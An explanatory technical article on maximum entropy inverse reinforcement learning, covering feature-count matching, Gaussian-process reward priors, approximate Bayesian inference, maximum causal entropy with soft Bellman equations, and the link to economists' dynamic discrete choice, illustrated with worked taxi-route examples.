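# Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Approximate Inference for Nonlinear Rewards

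## Inferring rewards from behaviour: the problem and the statistical tools

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function behind a person's or machine's recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Maximum entropy IRL models the probability of a behaviour as increasing exponentially with its reward. The calculations are manageable when the reward is a weighted sum of measured properties. Some of these calculations have no exact solution when the reward takes a more flexible form, so researchers use approximate inference.

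Taxi driving is a standard example. A GPS unit records a driver's routes but not the preferences that produced them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, collected over 100,000 miles of such data from 25 taxi drivers. Travel time alone does not explain route choice. In earlier research they cite, only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* also surveyed 21 students who drive regularly, asking them to choose among seven familiar routes under six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow. No more than eight students chose the same route under any condition, and 15 of the 21 changed route with the conditions. Drivers evidently weigh time against other things, and IRL tries to infer how much each matters to them.

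Inferring a reward function is more complicated than copying the driver's actions directly, but the result carries over to new traffic. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that repeating an expert's path down a highway fails because the traffic is different each time. Reward functions are also hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng can drive, but doubt that they could state the exact weights on following distance, speed, lane choice and the other factors in driving well.

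### The decision process

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward function r(s) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the driver reached that state.

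For the taxi data, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) models the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. Each state is a road segment and each action is a transition at an intersection. Rewards are negative because driving takes time and effort, and the destination is a state in which no further negative reward accumulates.

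A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

G(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest possible return.

A feature is a measured property of a state from which the reward is computed. The Pittsburgh model has 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The list x(s) contains the features of state s, and the table X contains these lists for all states. The demonstrations, 𝒟, are the recorded sequences of states and actions.

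### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The inverse problem is to find r, given 𝒟 and the MDP without its reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set as a key difficulty.

A small invented example shows why. A driver can get to work by the interstate, which takes 15 minutes over 12 miles and has 2 traffic lights, or by local roads, which take 20 minutes over 7 miles and have 9 lights. The driver always takes the interstate. Here are four candidate rewards, without discounting:

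| Candidate reward | Interstate | Local roads | Is the interstate optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per minute | −15 | −20 | Yes |
| −1 per traffic light | −2 | −9 | Yes |
| −1 per mile | −12 | −7 | No |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | Yes, tied |

The demonstrations rule out only the reward based on miles. The all-zero reward remains possible because it makes every route optimal, so no demonstrations could rule it out.

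Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set such differences aside. Differences that matter can have no effect on behaviour until circumstances change. Suppose the same driver moves to a town with a bypass (18 minutes, no lights) and a high street (12 minutes, 8 lights). The driver will take the high street if they dislike minutes and the bypass if they dislike lights, though either preference would have produced the same old commute. Later identifiability theorems state precisely what demonstrations can and cannot determine about the reward.

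Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards that separate the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. This excludes the all-zero reward, but it also assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Ziebart and colleagues object to a later method of this kind on the grounds that often no single reward makes imperfect behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This seems a serious limitation given how people choose routes.

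### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get useful behaviour without identifying the reward at all. They assume that the reward is linear in the features, r(s) = θ · x(s), where θ is an unknown list of weights. The weights then come out of the expectation:

G(π) = θ · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ x(s₀) + γ x(s₁) + γ² x(s₂) + … ]

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's expected feature counts: how much interstate, how many left turns and so on, with later ones discounted. Two policies with the same counts have the same return, whatever θ is. Near-matches are nearly as good. If the learner's counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, then

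| θ · μ(π) − θ · μ(expert) | ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The learner loses at most ε on the expert's own reward without ever knowing what that reward is.

Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its counts. Each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, solves the MDP for those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the collection. It stops when the margin falls to ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that it stops after a bounded number of rounds, and that some mixture of the collected policies then has counts within ε of the expert's.

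The expert's counts have to be estimated from data. With k features, their guarantee needs about 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 22 features, a 5% chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, this is roughly 30,000 trajectories. In practice far fewer can be enough. In a highway simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the algorithm reproduced all five, judged by eye.

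The weights from that experiment show that the method can match the expert's behaviour without recovering the expert's reward. For one driving style, the instruction was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The expert and the learned policy both spent all of their time in the middle lane. The learned weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, although nothing in the instruction or the driving favoured left over right. Any pair of sufficiently low weights would have kept the car in the middle, and Abbeel and Ng do not claim that theirs are the true ones.

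Matching the counts leaves a second ambiguity, because different behaviour can produce the same totals. Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. Ziebart and colleagues observe that a model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on that trip until it reached them. The maximum entropy model avoids this by using the distribution over routes that matches the required counts and is otherwise as random as possible.

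The guarantee also depends on the reward being linear in the given features. Abbeel and Ng note that linearity is no restriction if every state has its own feature, but then nothing learned about one road applies to another. They left nonlinear rewards as an open problem. Any solution must specify which nonlinear functions are plausible before any data are observed.

### Bayesian inference and Gaussian processes

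Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(r), a probability distribution over reward functions before any demonstrations. The likelihood p(𝒟 | r) is the probability of the demonstrations if r were the true reward. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

p(r | 𝒟) = p(𝒟 | r) p(r) / p(𝒟)

The denominator is the evidence, p(𝒟) = ∫ p(𝒟 | r) p(r) dr, which averages the likelihood over every reward that the prior allows. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, remark that one can generally ignore this normalising term, which is true when comparing two rewards under one prior. But when the prior has settings to choose, the evidence matters because it is the natural score for them. A prior spread over too many functions gives each data set little probability, and one that is too narrow leaves out the functions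 that would explain the data.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a prior over functions. The standard textbook, Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), defines it as a family of random variables in which every finite subset is jointly Gaussian (quoted in a tutorial by Broderick, 2026). For IRL, the variables are the rewards at different feature values. For any 50 states, the prior on their rewards is an ordinary Gaussian with a mean, usually zero, and a 50-by-50 covariance matrix K.

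The entries of K come from the kernel, a function that sets how strongly the rewards at two inputs vary together. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ ξ ‖x − x′‖² )

where β is the overall variance and ξ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. States with similar features get similar rewards. This is where the prior does its work, and also where it can go wrong, since it presumes that distance between feature values means something for the reward.

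In GP regression, the familiar use of the method, the analyst sees the function's values directly but with noise: y = r + noise, with noise variance σ². For a new input x⋆, let k⋆ be the list of its covariances with the observed inputs. The posterior for the reward at x⋆ is Gaussian, with

mean = k⋆ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x⋆, x⋆) − k⋆ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k⋆

For example, suppose there is a single observation, y = 2, with β = 1 and σ² = 0.25. At a new input whose correlation with the observed one is 0.8, the mean is 0.8 × 2 / 1.25 = 1.28, and the variance drops from 1 to 0.49. At an input with no correlation, the mean stays at 0 and the variance at 1, which shows that the observation provided no information there.

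These formulas are exact because the posterior is Gaussian. Up to constants, the log prior is −½ rᵀK⁻¹r and the log likelihood is −‖y − r‖² / 2σ². Both are quadratic in r, so their sum is too, and a distribution whose logarithm is a downward-curving quadratic is Gaussian. The evidence also has a closed form, the density of y under a Gaussian with covariance K + σ²I. The slowest step is inverting this matrix, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of observations.

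The argument fails for IRL because of the likelihood. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, note that regression needs pairs of inputs and outputs, whereas their method has only the expert's actions and no observed outputs y. The reward affects these actions through planning, and Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, attribute the intractable integral to this complicated likelihood.

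### Four ways out

Even with one unknown, the posterior can fail to be Gaussian. Let d be the reward of route A minus the reward of route B, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 9. Suppose the driver picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the routes are equally good. After the driver picks A once, the log posterior is −d²/18 − log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) plus a constant. The second term is not quadratic, so the posterior is skewed and no Gaussian matches it exactly. There are four usual ways to handle this.

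A point estimate keeps only the best-fitting value, here the peak of the posterior at d = 1.56. It takes little compute, and most neural networks are trained this way. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, warns that systems without explicit uncertainty can act spuriously in situations their training data hardly covered.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the same peak. The Gaussian's variance is the inverse of the curvature of the log posterior there, so a sharp peak gives a small variance and a flat one a large variance. In this example, the curvature is 0.254 and the variance is 3.93. The approximation uses only the shape of the posterior at the peak, so it misses a long tail or a second peak.

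Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The divergence cannot be computed directly, since it involves the unknown posterior. The way round is an identity:

log p(𝒟) = { E[log p(𝒟 | r)] − KL(q ‖ prior) } + KL(q ‖ posterior)

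with the expectation taken over q. The left side does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative. The part in braces is therefore a lower bound on the log evidence, and raising it brings q closer to the posterior. A bound close to the log evidence means a good fit, but the size of the gap is normally unknown. The choice of family matters as well. A common one treats all the unknowns as independent, which is convenient and discards every correlation between them.

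Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior instead of fitting a formula to it. In the simplest version, the algorithm proposes a small random change to the current reward. It always accepts the change if the posterior probability rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. The evidence cancels from this ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This can take very many steps, though, and each step requires evaluating the likelihood again, which in IRL generally means solving another planning problem.

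With a single unknown, numerical integration gives the right answer for comparison:

| Method | Mean or estimate | Standard deviation | Chance that B is really better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.07 | 2.17 | 16% | 0.500 |
| Point estimate | 1.56 | none | 0% | none |
| Laplace | 1.56 | 1.98 | 22% | 0.477 |
| Variational Gaussian | 2.05 | 2.13 | 17% | at least 0.495 |

MCMC would approach the exact result in the first row as the samples accumulated. The variational Gaussian does well here, but this problem has only one unknown and one peak, so its success is weak evidence about harder problems. A reward function over a road network has an unknown for every segment, and there is no exact result to check the approximation against.

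### Scoring an inferred reward

Comparing an inferred reward with the true one number by number would be unfair, since doubling every reward changes no decision. The usual score is the expected value difference, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward:

expected value difference = G(π⋆) − G(π̂)

π⋆ is optimal for the true reward, π̂ is optimal for the inferred one, and the true reward determines both returns. A smaller difference is better, and zero means the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the best possible. Levine and colleagues compute the difference both in the environment that produced the demonstrations and in new random ones. The commuting example shows why the second test is needed. If the driver really dislikes travel time but the algorithm infers a dislike of traffic lights, the difference is zero on the old commute but six minutes in the new town, because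 a driver following the inferred reward takes the bypass there.

The measure requires the true reward, which is known only in simulation. For the taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues instead had to measure how much of each real route their model predicted. The measure also scores only a single policy. A point estimate and a full posterior with the same mean lead to the same policy and so get the same score, even if the posterior correctly shows that the reward is almost unknown in half of the states.

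## How the maximum entropy model turns a reward into a probability of behaviour

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood p(𝒟 | r), which a reward function alone does not provide. The reward function ranks routes from best to worst, but it does not determine how often an imperfect driver takes the second-best one. The maximum entropy model provides the likelihood by making the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Ziebart and colleagues derived this rule in 2008 from the problem of matching feature counts.

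### From matched counts to an exponential rule

Let ζ be a path, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, and let f(ζ) be its feature counts, the sum of x(s) over the states on the path. The demonstrations have average counts f̃. The unknown is a probability P(ζ) for every possible path, subject to two conditions:

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

Many distributions usually satisfy both. Ziebart and colleagues choose among them by the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957. The entropy of a distribution is

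H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

Entropy is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely. The maximum entropy principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that meet the conditions. Any other choice would favour some paths without a basis in the feature counts.

The usual way to maximise something under constraints is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Here θ has one entry per feature and λ is a single number:

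H(P) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(ζ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ζ), and setting λ so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ))

Z is the partition function. The solution is unique because entropy is strictly concave and the conditions are linear.

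The reward enters only after this derivation, as an interpretation of θ. If r(s) = θ · x(s), then θ · f(ζ) is the total reward of the path, so the multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable.

For example, suppose that three routes to work include 0, 1 and 2 miles of interstate, and that a driver averages 1.5 miles per trip. Writing y for exp(θ), the matching condition is

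(y + 2y²) / (1 + y + y²) = 1.5

which simplifies to y² − y − 3 = 0. The positive root is y = 2.30, so θ = 0.83 and Z = 1 + 2.30 + 5.30 = 8.61. The maximum entropy distribution is in the last row of this table, below two others that also match:

| Distribution | 0 miles | 1 mile | 2 miles | Mean | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes the 0-mile route | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Never takes the 1-mile route | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
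| Maximum entropy | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.90 |

Each of the first two excludes a route altogether, though an average of 1.5 miles gives no reason to exclude any of them.

Gleave and Toyer also justify the model using a game. A forecaster announces P, then an opponent picks the true distribution from all those with the right mean. The forecaster's loss is the average of −log P(ζ) under that distribution. The maximum entropy distribution minimises the worst-case loss. In the example, its loss is log Z − 1.5θ = 0.90 whichever distribution the opponent picks, because the average of θ · f(ζ) depends only on the mean. A forecaster who gives the 0-mile route zero probability risks an infinite loss. This is a good argument for using the model as a cautious forecast, but it is not evidence that people choose routes this way.

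The formula also works only if Z is finite, and Z may be infinite if paths can be any length. Suppose every junction offers two ways to continue, each with a reward of −c. There are 2ⁿ paths of n steps, each with weight exp(−cn), so the sum grows without limit unless c is above log 2, about 0.69. Z can therefore diverge even when every reward is negative, as Ziebart and colleagues point out. A fixed horizon or discounted rewards remove the problem.

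### The same weights by maximum likelihood

There is a second way to reach the same θ. Assume the exponential form from the start and choose the weights that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood per demonstration is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z, which is the expected feature count under the model. The gradient is therefore

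∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or observed counts minus expected counts. It is zero exactly when the counts match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy give the same answer. L is also concave, because its matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor local peak.

In the interstate example, a search could start at θ = 0, where each route has probability one third. The expected count is 1.0 and the observed count is 1.5, so the gradient is 0.5 and θ should rise. At θ = 0.5 the expected count is 1.32 and the gradient is 0.18. At θ = 0.83 the gradient is zero. Across these values −L falls from 1.10 to 0.93 to 0.90, and 0.90 is also the maximum entropy in the table. The highest entropy over all matching distributions equals the lowest −L over all weights, a relation called duality.

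In a small sample, the driver may happen to take the 2-mile route every time. Then f̃ = 2 and no finite θ matches it, so the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows. One remedy is to require only an approximate match. Ziebart and colleagues cite Dudík and Schapire's result that this is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the log-likelihood, proportional to the absolute size of the weights. With a tolerance of 0.1, the expected count only has to reach 1.9, and θ stops at 2.38.

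The likelihood also changes the comparison between the four candidate rewards for the commute by interstate or local roads. Suppose the driver chooses between the two routes on 20 days and takes the interstate every time:

| Candidate reward | Chance of interstate on one day | Chance of interstate on all 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per minute | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| −1 per traffic light | 99.9% | 0.98 |
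| −1 per mile | 0.7% | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0 everywhere | 50% | 0.000001 |

The demonstrations are now evidence against the all-zero reward, which predicts that the driver is equally likely to take either route each morning and so makes 20 identical choices very unlikely. A reward based on minutes and one based on lights still explain the choices almost equally well, and the small difference between them depends only on scale. For example, −2 per minute would fit the choices better than −1 per light. Doubling a reward doesn't change the best route, but it makes the predicted behaviour more consistent. The size of the weights therefore measures how reliably the driver picks the better route.

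The likelihood derivation also works for any reward function, because the total reward of a path can replace θ · f(ζ). Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification does not apply when the reward is nonlinear, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

### A distribution over paths, not over rewards

The probabilities 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62 describe how the driver's route varies from day to day if θ is 0.83, not how certain we should be about θ. One trip of 1 mile and one of 2 miles have a mean length of 1.5 miles, which gives θ = 0.83. A set of 2,000 trips with the same mean gives the same θ and the same route probabilities. But the usual large-sample formula puts the standard error of θ at about 0.03 for 2,000 trips and 1.0 for two, though the formula is very crude for so few trips.

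The path distribution can be widely spread even when there is little uncertainty about the reward. Thousands of trips divided evenly among the three routes would establish almost beyond doubt that θ is close to zero, and the path distribution would then have the highest entropy possible. Maximum entropy IRL as Ziebart and colleagues published it returns a point estimate of the reward. Getting a posterior requires combining its likelihood with a prior over rewards, which the maximum entropy principle does not provide.

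### Why random transitions break the 2008 form

In the derivation so far, each action leads to one certain next state, as it does in the Pittsburgh road model. Ziebart and colleagues extended the model to random transitions by imagining that chance settles everything in advance. Let o be a complete list of outcomes, one for every action in every state. Given o, the process is deterministic and has its own partition function Z(θ, o). Averaging over all possible lists gives a path distribution, but there are far too many lists to compute it. They therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every list. This leads to

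P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ) × Π T(s′ | s, a)

where the product covers the transitions along the path.

An invented example shows where the approximate formula goes wrong. A driver can take a main road with a total reward of 0, or a mountain pass that is clear half of the time, and learns whether the pass is clear only on arrival. The pass has a reward of 2 when clear and −10 when blocked, so its expected reward is −4. The formula gives the main road a weight of 1, the clear pass ½e² = 3.69 and the blocked pass ½e⁻¹⁰, which is almost 0. Once these weights are divided by their total, the formula predicts that the driver takes the pass 79% of the time and nearly always finds it clear. No driver could achieve this, because the pass would be blocked on half of the visits.

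The assumption of a constant Z fails here, since Z is 8.39 when the pass is clear and 1.00 when it is blocked. But dropping the assumption does not solve the problem. Under the exact average over outcomes, the driver takes the pass 44% of the time, again almost only when it is clear. That would be reasonable for someone who had heard a traffic report before leaving. The mistake is to treat the outcome as something the driver knows when choosing.

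Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe the error as letting the agent ignore chance in exchange for a penalty. The approximate formula values the pass at log(½e² + ½e⁻¹⁰) = 1.31. This is the reward of a clear pass minus log 2, as though the driver could guarantee good conditions by accepting a penalty of 0.69. Gleave and Toyer show the same risk-seeking in a small example with a safe path and a gamble.

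In IRL, the approximation distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the real driver is cautious and takes the pass on only 1.8% of trips. The −10 for a blocked pass hardly affects the approximate formula, so it cannot explain the caution. To reproduce the 1.8%, the reward for a clear pass would have to fall from 2 to −3.3. We would then wrongly infer that the driver avoids the pass because of a dislike of mountain roads rather than of getting stuck.

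Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the original argument for the formula heuristic and give a rigorous one. Let q(ζ) be the product of the starting and transition probabilities along a path. They prove that the formula gives exactly the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from q among all those that match the feature counts. When transitions are certain, q is 1 for every feasible path from a fixed start, and the problem reduces to maximising entropy. The formula is still risk-seeking, because the solution can differ from q in any respect, including how often the pass is clear, although differing from q increases the KL divergence.

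### Maximum causal entropy and soft values

The 2010 paper repairs the model by holding the transition probabilities fixed and maximising only the randomness of the driver's choices. The causal entropy of a policy is

E[ −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

with the sum over time steps. The word "causal" means that each action depends only on what has happened so far. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, give the same reading in recent work on games with very large populations.

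Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole path is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the total would therefore favour some actions merely because their results are unpredictable. When transitions are deterministic, their entropy is zero, so maximising path entropy and maximising causal entropy give the same model.

The result of Snoswell and colleagues is also closely related. If a policy generates the paths, P(ζ) is q(ζ) times the product of the action probabilities. The q(ζ) cancels in the KL divergence, which leaves the negative causal entropy. So the 2010 model optimises the same quantity as the 2008 formula but allows only distributions that some policy could produce.

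To solve the new problem, attach multipliers θ to the feature counts as before. For any given θ, the task is to find the policy that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, and one can do this by working backwards from the end. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s. At a single decision, the policy should maximise

Σ π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) ]

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that π(a | s) is proportional to exp Q(s, a). In full:

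π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions

Substituting this policy back into the expression above gives exactly V(s), so V(s) is the value of being in the state before making the decision. The value of an action one step earlier is then

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

These are the soft Bellman equations, and V is the soft value. The ordinary Bellman equations, which define optimal behaviour, are the same except that V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The soft value is always a little higher than this maximum. With two equally good actions, the difference is log 2, or about 0.69. If one of the two is worse by 5, the difference is about 0.007.

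Chance now enters only through an average over next states, and the policy cannot influence that average. In the mountain example Q is −4 for the pass and 0 for the main road, so the driver takes the pass 1.8% of the time:

| Model | Chance of taking the pass | Chance that it is clear when taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, exact average over outcomes | 44% | nearly 100% |
| 2008, constant Z | 79% | nearly 100% |
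| Maximum causal entropy | 1.8% | 50% |

With a finite horizon, one backward pass solves the equations. With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, repeated updating converges to a unique solution because each update multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Without discounting, that guarantee no longer holds, but Alkır and colleagues restore it for long-run average rewards by modifying the transition probabilities used in the update.

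Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model in a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. The models were trained on five 40-step sequences and then used to predict the agents' actions. Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted actions better than the 2008 treatment of chance. The comparison is fairer because the simulated agents followed optimal policies with randomly drawn planning horizons, not the maximum entropy rule, but the simulated world was very small.

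In another experiment, they tested learning from poor demonstrations by adding noise to an optimal controller for a hovering helicopter and recording five simulated flights. A maximum margin method did badly because no cost function made flights like these optimal. The causal model learned a cost function whose optimal controller did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better.

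### The likelihood for any reward function

The probability of a demonstrated action is exp(Q − V), so the log-likelihood of all the demonstrations is a sum over every recorded state and action:

log P(𝒟 | r) = Σ ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

The full probability of a path also includes the starting and transition probabilities, but these do not depend on r and so do not affect the fit. Each term is zero or negative. It is close to zero when the driver chose something much better than the alternatives, and very negative when the driver passed up something much better. Levine and colleagues use this formula in GPIRL, their Gaussian process method, and Jin and colleagues use it in DGP-IRL, which has a deep Gaussian process reward. The formula does not include the features and requires only a reward for each state, whatever function produced that reward.

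When transitions are certain and there is no discounting, the formula reduces to the original one. Q(s, a) is then r(s) + V(s′), where s′ is the next state on the path. Adding up Q − V along the path cancels every soft value except the first:

log P(ζ | r) = Σ r(s) − V(s₀)

The soft value of the starting state is log Z, the log of the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from that state. The log-likelihood of the demonstrated paths is concave in the rewards, because it is a linear function of the rewards minus log Z terms, which are convex. With a fixed Gaussian prior, the posterior over rewards therefore has a single peak, though it is not Gaussian.

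Neither property is guaranteed when transitions are random. The soft values no longer cancel exactly, because the value of the state the driver reached differs from the average over the states the driver might have reached. Gleave and Toyer note that the model is then only approximately equivalent to feature matching for a finite number of demonstrations. The log-likelihood may also stop being concave.

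Discounting has a similar effect. To keep the equivalence, Gleave and Toyer multiply the term for step t by γᵗ, so later choices count for less. GPIRL and DGP-IRL discount future rewards inside Q but give every recorded choice full weight. They maximise the ordinary likelihood of the soft policy, which is sensible but does not exactly match discounted feature counts.

Levine and colleagues observe that maximising the likelihood directly, with each state's reward as a separate free parameter, is unlikely to find a reward with any meaningful structure, and the result would not carry over to new states. The methods for nonlinear rewards differ mainly in the structure they impose.

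### The Boltzmann model based on optimal values

A simpler model also makes better actions exponentially more likely. It sets

P(a | s) ∝ exp Q⋆(s, a)

where Q⋆ is the value of taking action a and then behaving optimally. This is often called a Boltzmann model. The first Bayesian IRL method, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, used it. The only difference from the causal entropy policy is that Q⋆ comes from the ordinary Bellman equations, but this is enough to change the predictions.

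Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three routes from A to B that have the same total reward. Routes 1 and 2 begin on the same road and divide later, while route 3 is separate from the start. In the maximum entropy model, each route has a probability of one third. In the Boltzmann model, the driver at A chooses between two equally good roads and takes each one half the time, so route 3 has a probability of one half and routes 1 and 2 have one quarter each. The Boltzmann probabilities are different for the return trip because the routes divide in different places.

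Soft values correct this. The shared road leads to two equally good routes, so its soft value is log 2 higher than route 3's. The driver takes the shared road two thirds of the time, and then chooses routes 1 and 2 equally often.

The Boltzmann model can even give a worse route a higher probability than the best one. If route 1 has an extra reward of 0.2, the Boltzmann model gives it a probability of 30% and route 3 a probability of 45%. The maximum entropy model gives 38% to route 1 and 31% to each of the others. Researchers who study sequence models call the Boltzmann model's problem label bias. In IRL, it makes the fitted reward depend partly on where the roads fork.

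The maximum entropy model has a related weakness. Suppose the map divides route 3 into two versions that differ only in which side of a car park they pass. The model now gives each of the four paths a probability of a quarter, so route 3's share rises from a third to a half, although nothing the driver cares about has changed. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. The Boltzmann model would leave route 3's share at a half. Counting paths makes sense when the paths are real alternatives, and the modeller has to decide which paths qualify. For the taxi drivers, the maximum entropy model predicted unseen routes somewhat better than the Boltzmann model.

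### The same equations in economics

Economists arrived at nearly the same model two decades earlier. In their model, called dynamic discrete choice, the decision-maker always takes the best action, but the researcher sees only part of the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the correspondence in detail.

The reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random shock that the driver observes before choosing and the researcher never observes. On a particular morning, the shock might be an errand that makes the local roads convenient. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, then the choice probabilities are

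π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a)/σ ) / Σ exp( Q(s, a′)/σ )

and the expected value of the best option, before the driver sees the shocks, is σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). With σ = 1, these are the soft policy and the soft value.

Under this interpretation, the extra log 2 is the added value of a road that keeps two routes open instead of one, because the driver can wait and see which turns out better that day. The Boltzmann model leaves this benefit out. Rawat and Rust point out that the model treats shocks inconsistently, since they affect the current choice but not the value of future ones.

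The correspondence depends on restrictive assumptions. The shocks must follow a Gumbel distribution, which is convenient because it leads to simple formulas, whereas a normal distribution does not. They must also be independent from one step to the next, given the observed state. A driver who avoids a particular bridge all week violates this assumption, and the model would attribute each detour to an independent shock.

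The two fields also interpret the randomness differently. In economics, the entropy term is the average benefit from shocks that the researcher cannot see, so a driver who takes a low-reward route had a good reason that day. In IRL, the entropy term is a bonus for randomising, which lets researchers treat departures from the best route as mistakes. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so observed routes cannot show which is right. But the interpretation determines whether a navigation system that always sent the driver along the highest-reward route would correct the driver's errors or override the driver's reasons.

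## Computing the likelihood: sums over every possible path

The log-likelihood contains log Z, and Z has a term for every path the driver could have taken. This is a problem even when the reward is linear and we only want the best-fitting weights. In the Pittsburgh road model, each segment leads to about three others, so there are roughly 3⁵⁰, or 7 × 10²³, ways to drive 50 segments. Each gradient step changes the weights, which changes every term in the sum.

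### Adding up paths without listing them

Different paths often end with the same segments. Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming, which computes the total for each shared ending once and then reuses it. Let Z(s) be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from s to the destination. All of these paths include the reward of s, so

Z(s) = exp(r(s)) × Σ Z(s′)

where the sum covers the possible next states and Z is 1 at the destination.

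For example, suppose a driver wants to get from A to D. Roads lead from A to B and C, from B to C and D, and from C to D only. B has one traffic light, C has two, and each light has a reward of −1. The backward pass starts at the destination:

Z(D) = 1

Z(C) = e⁻² × 1 = 0.135

Z(B) = e⁻¹ × (1 + 0.135) = 0.418

Z(A) = 0.418 + 0.135 = 0.553

Listing the three paths gives the same total, e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³ = 0.553. Avoiding the list saves almost no computation here, but it saves a huge amount on a real map.

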